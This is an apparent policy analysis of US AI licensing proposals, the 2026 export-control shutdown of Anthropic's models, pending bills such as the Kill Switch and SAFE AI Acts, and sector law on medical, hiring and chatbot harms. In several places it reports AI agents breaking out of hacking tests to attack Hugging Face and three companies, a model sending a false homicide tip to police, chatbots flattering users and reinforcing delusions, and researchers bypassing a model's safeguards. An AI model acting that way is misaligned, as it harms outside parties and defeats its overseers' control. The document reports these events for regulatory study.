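Senators took up the idea in 2023, when an outline from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Developers of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would also have needed a licence, so the plan would have covered the kind of software that led Detroit police to Robert Williams. To get a licence, a company would have had to test its models before deployment, manage its data and risks, and report harmful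 incidents.

Many researchers doubted that licensing would work. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) asked whether regulators could carry out the most popular proposals, including licensing. They warned that licensing needs measurable criteria and officials skilled enough to apply them, and that government was short of both. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in an essay that June that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They said it would work only if everyone able to train a powerful model complied, and that more people would be able to train one as costs fell.

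Blumenthal and Josh Hawley returned in 2025 with a bill that would have required developers of advanced models to take part in a federal safety evaluation programme before anyone could use their models in interstate or foreign commerce (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

### From application to appeal

Legislators first have to decide who needs a licence. Thresholds based on compute, research spending or revenue would limit the requirement to a few developers. Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead require every AI company to hold a public charter, as national banks do, and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new federal authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve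 the rest. Her framework, which isn't yet a bill, doesn't define "AI company", so a hospital that trains its own software might not know whether to apply.

The applicant then has to give officials evidence. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, developers would hand over the model itself and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

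Much of this evidence comes from the company, which may not understand its own model. OpenAI's staff misjudged the June alarm about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, so an honest application filed the next day might not have mentioned the alarm. Jayapal would make executives sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, which should discourage lying but can't reveal what the executives don't know. Letting officials test the model themselves or work inside the company is more useful.

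Testers are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that any requirement to pass an assessment will be only as strong as CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. It also questions whether private assessors are the best choice, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine and government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

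Gottheimer's bill would require a review after any substantial modification as well as for new models, and developers modify their models constantly. If five companies each released six important models a year, and each review took one team 30 days, the new models alone would take 900 team-days, which three teams could handle. Reviews of modifications would add to that. The teams would also need people whom AI companies want to hire. Demand for private auditors is about to jump because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external ones, Hashim and colleagues report.

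Even a well-staffed agency would have no agreed safety standard to apply. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but someone still has to decide how much hacking ability is too much. The agency could refuse any model that can do something dangerous, but by December 2026 that might have kept every leading model off the market. Or it could refuse only models that add to what people can already do with existing ones, but then a series of models could become very dangerous, with each only slightly worse than the last.

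*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes, as a partial remedy, that the government publish the level of automated hacking ability that triggers a review. US export rules have taken this approach for decades, stating the encryption key length or processor speed at which controls begin while officials kept their methods of assessment secret. Under the proposal, companies would know when to expect a review but not what result would pass.

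When a developer needs approval, the deadline matters almost as much as the standard, because an agency can stop a model simply by being slow. Gottheimer's bill avoids this by giving the NSA 30 days, which can be extended once by another 30, and letting the company go ahead if the government misses the deadline. If the NSA meets it, the company must generally follow the agency's recommendations before going ahead. An understaffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through under this bill, rather than hold up safe ones as it would under a law with no deadline.

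A company that is refused a license can normally ask a US court to overturn the decision, but its model may be out of date before the court rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights (its trained parameters) count as speech, but wants any law that licenses them to include the protections the First Amendment gives speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that had to approve films before they were shown. The board had to decide quickly, and to stop a film it had to go to court and prove its case. Applying these requirements to AI would speed up appeals, but it would also put the burden of proof on the regulator, which knows less about the model than the company does.

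None of these steps helps if the model causes harm before the company applies for a licence. OpenAI never intended to release the more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, so it would never have needed a release licence for it. A law could require approval before a company uses a model internally, but internal use is harder to define than release. Researchers run unfinished versions of a model all the time, and requiring a licence for each would halt their work. The law would have to specify when experiments become use, such as when a model gets access to the company's own code or to the internet.

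### The export-control letter

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement. It called for voluntary reviews in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released only days earlier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the letter required an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and that the ban covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off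 for everyone that evening.

Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Officials feared that attackers could do the same. Anthropic replied that other models already available could do this work and that defenders did it routinely, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. According to the Atlantic Council piece, a White House official told Politico anonymously that the government turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

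The government and Anthropic disagreed partly about which standard to apply. The government objected to what the model could do once someone bypassed its safeguards, while Anthropic asked whether the model could do anything new. No law or published rule specified which standard to use.

A second letter on 26 June made an exception for certain trusted partners. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated in private, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules.

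OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 through a two-week "gated rollout" during which only some organisations had access. De Mooy describes the review process that summer as informal, without published criteria or timelines. She thinks it rested on government pressure and on the laboratories' probable judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

The framework for voluntary reviews was due in August. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the White House showed a draft to the frontier laboratories for comment but not to the public. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. In October, Conner listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

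### Arbitrary power and feasibility

Writing for Just Security within days of the June order, two lawyers criticized it for nearly opposite reasons. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it contained the beginnings of a workable system but should have been mandatory. The export-control letter made both complaints look right, because it left Anthropic with an obligation that was mandatory in practice but had no published rules.

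Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* calls for AI policy based on transparency and evidence instead of closed-door reactions to reports the public can't read. The government was also inconsistent, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March while the Commerce Department kept an agreement to test the company's models before release. This doesn't prove that officials acted in bad faith, but anyone who suspected them of punishing a company they disliked would have had no published standard to check the decision against.

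Opponents of licensing can fairly see June as a preview of how officials would use a licensing power. But the government already had that power through export controls, and used it ten days after saying it did not intend to require licenses. Voting down every licensing bill would leave those controls in place. A statute with a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal would be better than a letter, provided that it also limited the use of export controls against finished models. Otherwise, officials who lost under the new law could use export controls instead.

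The Atlantic Council piece also calls for legislation, because a later president could reverse any reform made by executive order. It argues that export controls are poorly suited to this job. They usually block a particular use, such as weapons development, but in June the government used them to cut off an entire service for all foreigners.

The sceptics of 2023 were partly wrong about feasibility, since enforcement against the leading US developers is clearly possible. The government got a frontier model off the market in a few hours. It could do this because Anthropic is an American company and runs the model on computers it controls.

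Choosing the right model to stop is much harder, and the events of June give little reason to think officials can do it reliably. The warning came from Amazon's researchers even though the Commerce Department had its own testing agreement with Anthropic. When Fable 5 returned, officials had still not published any test that the model had failed or passed.

The order also couldn't affect foreign models. In mid-June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and CAISI judged it about as good overall as an American model from six months earlier. On 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that everyone would have to comply still applies, because a US licence can't keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for long.

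It may also make American models less attractive abroad. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that the power to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm American AI companies and the economies that depend on them. A predictable licence would reduce that fear, though foreign customers would still depend on decisions in Washington.

### What Congress could pass instead

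Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It comes closer to a plain licence than any other current bill, because developers could not release an advanced model without approval. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the administration's existing practice.

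The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The sponsors published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would provide for due process and civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections.

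The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A release licence could not do that, because the research happens before there is anything to release.

The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about six months. Some of the delay may be unavoidable, since CAISI would need to write standards and hire evaluators. But in the meantime, the government could stop a model without a standard to judge it by, which is roughly what happened in June.

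Anthropic's leaked draft, from October, shows what a developer might write after such an experience. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices, but the evaluators could certify themselves as qualified. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, pointing out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

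Going to court first is a defensible safeguard, and it resembles what the Supreme Court required of Maryland's film censors. But a judge with no technical staff would have to settle a question that divides experts, with instructions that mention only one side of the tradeoff. The draft would also never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would override the state frontier laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on agents that escape.

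Anthropic's head of federal affairs said after the leak that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The outline Amodei published on 30 November is closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's own draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, evaluators embedded in companies, and government power to block unsafe models. The outline isn't bill text, however, and the October draft shows that wording can undo much of the principle behind a bill.

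The table compares these proposals with two that would not create a general licence.

| Proposal | Is approval needed before release? | Who examines models or incidents | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Models must meet government standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |
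| American AI Security Act | Review required, but release can go ahead if the government is late | NSA | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Department of Homeland Security, from incident reports | Department of Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's October draft | No | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

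### The Kill Switch Act and the breach

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government intervene after something has gone wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

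The bill covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. If a company offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That minimum comes to about $1.4 million a day, so for a company just above it, the maximum fine would be about 15 times what the system brings in each day.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill probably would not have covered that attack. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means tests where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke in. The government could argue, and a court might accept, that the incident happened outside the test because Hugging Face never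 agreed to take part in one.

The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released its prototype. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was so new that it could hardly have earned $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a new system, the revenue test would exempt every model in its first months on the market, including the most capable one available. Lieu and Moran may have drafted most of the bill before they knew about the breach, since two days is very little time to write one.

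The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers want to see whether a model will do dangerous things in a safe place, and a company that had to report every time it did might test less. But several of the incidents of 2026 began in tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Legislators could keep the exclusion for anything that stays inside the test environment and require a report as soon as a model reaches a computer whose owner hasn't consented. They would also have to extend the bill to unreleased models.

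A shutdown power has some Republican support beyond Moran. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### Do licences protect incumbents?

Libertarians and critics of the industry both expect licensing to favour the companies that already dominate AI. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns of regulatory capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

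Revenue and spending thresholds would address much of this objection. A start-up that spends $5 million on training would have no obligations under the Kill Switch Act. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft Great American AI Act would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from all its frontier duties, and that the state frontier laws contain no such blanket exemption.

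These tests don't help a company that has just outgrown them. If approval cost $10 million per model and a developer released four models a year (both numbers are invented), the $40 million total would be 8% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.2% for one that earns $20 billion. A growing company might stay small or sell itself to a larger one to avoid the sudden jump in costs. Legislators could soften this by charging fees in proportion to revenue and using them to pay for model testing.

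Each exemption also reduces safety, because a company with almost no revenue can still train a dangerous model. Training cost is a better basis for an exemption than revenue, since few small companies can spend $100 million on one model. But it would still exempt models that reproduce a dangerous ability cheaply, so legislators have to choose between missing some of these models and putting small developers through the same process as large ones.

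The events of 2026 provide evidence both for and against the charge. The government's informal system hit Anthropic, one of the most established AI companies, harder than any other. But the White House also let the frontier laboratories comment on a draft framework that a new competitor couldn't read, and the heads of two of those laboratories attended the G7 lunch with Trump. An informal system may therefore favour incumbents more than a public licence would, because success depends on knowing the officials.

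Jayapal's charter would use licensing against the largest companies. A company could own AI models or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and chartered companies would have to stay out of search and social media. Workers and the public would have representatives on each board. But every small developer would also need a charter and have to pay lawyers to get it.

The paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology criticizes the industry's own proposals on different grounds, arguing that most of them deal with catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Gottheimer's bill has the same limit. The NSA would check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, so a model that ranked job applicants unfairly could pass.

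## What sector rules catch and what they miss

Patients, job applicants and children who use chatbots depend mostly on medical device, discrimination and consumer protection laws. These laws don't mention frontier models, and some are decades old. People who want to put present harms first rely heavily on them, so these laws should be judged by the same criteria as compute thresholds and licences, including which harms they address, how early they do so, and whether anyone enforces them.

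### Approval of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A program that looks for tumours in scans is a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2016 law excludes software for hospital administration, patient records or encouraging a healthy lifestyle. The law also excludes some software that advises doctors, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves.

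The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle-risk class, and their makers generally must show that a new product is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and performance to one already on sale. Makers of the riskiest devices need clinical evidence. After a sale, makers must report injuries and malfunctions, and the FDA can order a recall.

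AI software fits this system poorly because its makers keep changing it. Since 2022 a maker has been able to submit a plan describing future changes and how it will assess them. If a change follows the plan and the device stays safe and effective, the maker doesn't have to apply again. Legislators who want frontier developers to get approval for substantial modifications could use the same approach, although it works only for changes the developer can foresee.

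Between 1995 and June 2026, the FDA authorised about 1,450 AI devices. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 on the agency's list as of September. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that the devices are concentrated in specialties that rely on images, and that many other busy areas of medicine have few.

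None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that do. One idea is to test them first on benchmarks and then in clinical use, somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. Doctors and patients already ask general chatbots for medical advice. A chatbot is unlikely to count as a device if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment, so the FDA's rules may not cover the medical AI that people use most.

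The FDA also has limited ways to tell how well a device works after approval. Congress has asked it to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use.

### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, built its sepsis predictor into that software. The tool calculated a score from routine data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score was high.

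Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases when they tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The tool flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those warnings, about one in eight, were correct. It did pick up 183 patients whom doctors hadn't treated promptly, but staff who get so many false alarms may well start to ignore the warnings.

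The study didn't show that the tool caused any deaths, since doctors could still spot sepsis without it. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't adjusted the tool as a hospital should before using it. Epic later overhauled the tool. The objection may be fair, but it means each hospital has to find out whether a product works on its own patients.

No frontier rule would have covered this tool, because it was a regression formula, like the hiring formula that a laptop could fit in seconds, and Epic was not training frontier models. Sector regulation didn't catch it in time either, because the FDA had not reviewed it before hospitals adopted it. In 2022 the agency advised that software that raises an alarm about sepsis counts as a device. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's more recent guidance on decision-support software as somewhat deregulatory.

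### Discrimination law in hiring

US employment law prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, age and some other characteristics, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral excludes far more of one group than another.

The software in the iTutorGroup case allegedly rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, which is disparate treatment. Few employers would write such a rule today. But a tool trained on a company's past hires might learn to favor recent graduates and so reject older applicants without anyone intending it. Those applicants would probably have to argue disparate impact.

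Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and a tool passes 250 of the men and 150 of the women. The pass rates are 50% for men and 30% for women, a ratio of 0.6. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that the tool measures something the job requires. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by pointing to an equally effective method that would exclude fewer women. This approach suits AI well because counting rejections doesn't require understanding how the tool reached its decisions.

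The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal enforcer, no longer enforces disparate-impact liability. President Trump ordered agencies to stop doing so in April 2025, and the EEOC told its staff to close disparate-impact complaints by that September. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the department thinks an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. By October the EEOC was close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

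Applicants can still sue under federal or state law, because the Justice Department's opinion changes neither (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination (Mondaq, *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*). But private lawyers are a poor substitute for the EEOC, which can compel an employer to provide information early in a case (Carrier Management, 2025). An applicant's lawyer usually has to file a lawsuit before they can do the same, and needs grounds to file one.

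The largest private case shows how slow this can be. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants, after companies using it rejected him more than 100 times. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March a federal judge let applicants argue disparate impact under the age-discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. In June, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the applicants can't see the most obvious evidence.

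Workday denies discriminating and says its tools consider only job qualifications. In November it asked the judge to break up the group of 15,000. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* reports that the judge will hold a hearing in March 2027, four years after Mobley sued, on whether the case can proceed as a class action. No court has yet decided whether the software is biased.

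New York City's audit law was supposed to find bias without a lawsuit. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller judged the law's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city has promised to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended.

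### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law would have made companies look for bias before anyone sued them. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, complete yearly impact assessments and report to the state attorney general. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the replacement, SB 26-189, drops all three requirements and focuses on what companies must tell people.

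From 1 January 2027 the new law will apply when an automated system "materially influences" a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or access to essential government services. The company must tell people in advance that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against them, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. They can then ask it to correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained person with authority to override the system reconsider the decision. (US lenders have had a similar duty for decades, since they must tell rejected applicants the main reasons.)

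These rights should help someone whom a company rejected because its records listed the wrong salary. They are less useful against bias, because a rejected applicant learns about only one decision. Someone has to compare many decisions to discover that a system rejects too many older people, and the new law doesn't require companies to do so.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). It isn't clear when enforcement can begin. Under a court order that settled the early stages of xAI's lawsuit, described in Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, xAI can wait for the state's final rules before asking a judge to block the law. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules on that request, so companies may for a while have duties that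 nobody can enforce.

Colorado's draft rules came out on 6 October. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce complains that the attorney general has only made a non-binding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wants at least a year between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. Businesses do need time to adapt, but Colorado passed its original law in 2024, and another year would put the first duties close to 2028.

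### Consumer law reaches the frontier

Consumer protection law applies the most broadly of the three. Since 1938 federal law has prohibited "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair, under the federal definition, if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Neither test depends on how much compute a company used to train its model.

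The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can demand documents, then ask a court for penalties and changes to a product. In January 2026 Kentucky brought the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, accusing Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports.

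Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* describes claims of product liability, negligence, and deceptive and unfair trade practices. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that several states had sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages, changes to the chatbot and OpenAI's profits from young users who were harmed. OpenAI says it has protections for teenagers and will keep improving them. It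 introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so some of the allegations may concern older versions. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

Although the states' consumer lawsuits are largely about children, they also deal with loss of control. One complaint refers to "cyberhacking agents", and Idaho's alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The states also want OpenAI banned from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values. A state judge would probably struggle to decide whether a model meets that condition.

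The FTC's investigation also covers a mixture of issues. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. That month's incidents included an Anthropic model sending a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

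General consumer law is therefore being applied to the same developers as SB 53, and to some of the same conduct. That weakens the claim that only special frontier laws can apply to these companies. A regulator with no AI statute can also demand internal records about rogue agents, which California's reporting rules did not produce after the attack on Hugging Face.

A deception case depends on what a company told its customers, so a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less, without making its model any safer. Officials must also choose to bring these cases. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas in November, so new officials will decide what to do with two of the eight lawsuits. Attorneys general of both parties have sued, which makes the new officials less likely to drop the cases.

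### Weaknesses the three systems share

Sector rules often put duties on companies that use a tool but can't inspect it. An employer can count how many older applicants Workday's software rejects, but it can't easily find out why. Colorado will require developers to describe a system's training data and known limitations to the companies that use it, which should help. But Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law holds developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

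Workday argues that it makes no hiring decisions for its customers. If the court agrees, applicants may have to sue employers one at a time, and each employer could truthfully say that it didn't design the software.

A fault in one piece of software can affect many employers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, though many of them use it for payroll or purchasing, and it says most customers never used one of the three features in dispute. A fault in a frontier model can spread further, because other companies build products for several sectors on top of it. If a model tends to agree with whatever its user believes, it could reassure a patient who needs a doctor, support a manager's prejudice against an older applicant and encourage a teenager's paranoia. The FDA, the EEOC and an attorney general might each receive a complaint about one of these cases without knowing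 about the others, although the developer could perhaps fix all three problems at once.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about chatbots that flatter users and reinforce delusions. But a letter can't replace a regulator with the power to test the underlying model. The need for such a regulator is the strongest reason for people who care mainly about present harms to want some oversight of frontier developers.

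Except for the rules on medical devices, most of this law also applies after the harm has happened. Mobley could sue only after he was rejected, and families have sued OpenAI over the deaths of their relatives. The threat of a lawsuit can deter companies, but only if they expect someone to find out. Boursorama reports that experts think there are few lawsuits over hiring tools partly because applicants don't know employers use them. Colorado's notices would help inform applicants.

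A shortage of staff makes each of these problems worse. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) predicts that the retreat from disparate impact will make algorithmic hiring harder for the agency to investigate, and lists staffing and budget limits among the agency's other difficulties. Colorado is especially vulnerable to a shortage because nobody else can sue under its new law if the attorney general is too busy. More money would solve the shortage, but it wouldn't let an employer see inside a model or help a regulator recognise a fault that has spread across sectors.

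### Three cases under both kinds of rule

The table applies the US law of December 2026 to three cases.

| Case | Sector or general law | When it applies | Against whom | State frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring filter rejects older applicants | Age-discrimination law | After a rejection | The employer, and possibly the software company | Does not apply |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager's self-harm | Consumer protection, product liability and state chatbot laws | Chatbot laws apply from launch, most lawsuits after harm | The company that offers the chatbot, and possibly the model's developer | Does not treat this as a catastrophic risk |
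| An agent attacks another company's systems | Negligence law, and possibly consumer protection | After the attack | The agent's developer or operator | Requires a safety plan beforehand, but not always a report afterwards |

In the hiring case, if someone set an age limit in the filter, the EEOC can still sue the employer, because that is intentional discrimination. If the filter learned from past hiring data to reject older people, the applicants would probably have to sue without the EEOC, and their chances under federal law would depend on where they live. The federal appeals courts covering Illinois, Florida and some other states don't let job applicants argue disparate impact by age. Applicants in Illinois can still rely on a state law against discriminatory AI. New York City's audit wouldn't help, because it compares applicants by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age.

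A frontier law would add nothing even if the filter ran on the world's most capable model, because unfair rejections wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk.

In the chatbot case, the company that offers the product often also built the model, so regulators can act against the developer directly. California's companion chatbot law requires a company to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and this requirement applies before anyone is hurt. An attorney general can sue over misleading safety claims, and a family can sue over a death. If a small company had built the chatbot on someone else's model, it would be easier to pursue than the developer, but it might have little money and no ability to retrain the model.

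One death is far too few to count as a catastrophe under frontier AI laws. Even if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides, SB 53 might not apply, because the deaths would not be a single incident. Utah's failed HB 286 would have been an exception, since it also covered child protection.

The agent case belongs to no sector. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, and the alarm that OpenAI's staff misjudged in June would be useful evidence. Under California law, OpenAI could not escape liability simply by arguing that its agents acted on their own. But damages would cover only Hugging Face's losses, which were small compared with what a similar attack on a hospital or a bank might cost.

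The FTC might also act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents following their instructions in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC would have to show that the attack falls under a law about injury to consumers, which is easier if agents steal customers' data than if they steal the answers to a test. Two bills would make this unnecessary by letting victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

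All these remedies would come after the agents had escaped. SB 53 applies earlier, but the safety plan it requires didn't keep OpenAI's agents contained. The government evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act could step in before a developer used a model internally. But the attack on Hugging Face began during a test, and the UK AI Security Institute had an incident in its own testing the same month. A law that sends evaluators into laboratories would also need rules for how those evaluators confine the models they test.
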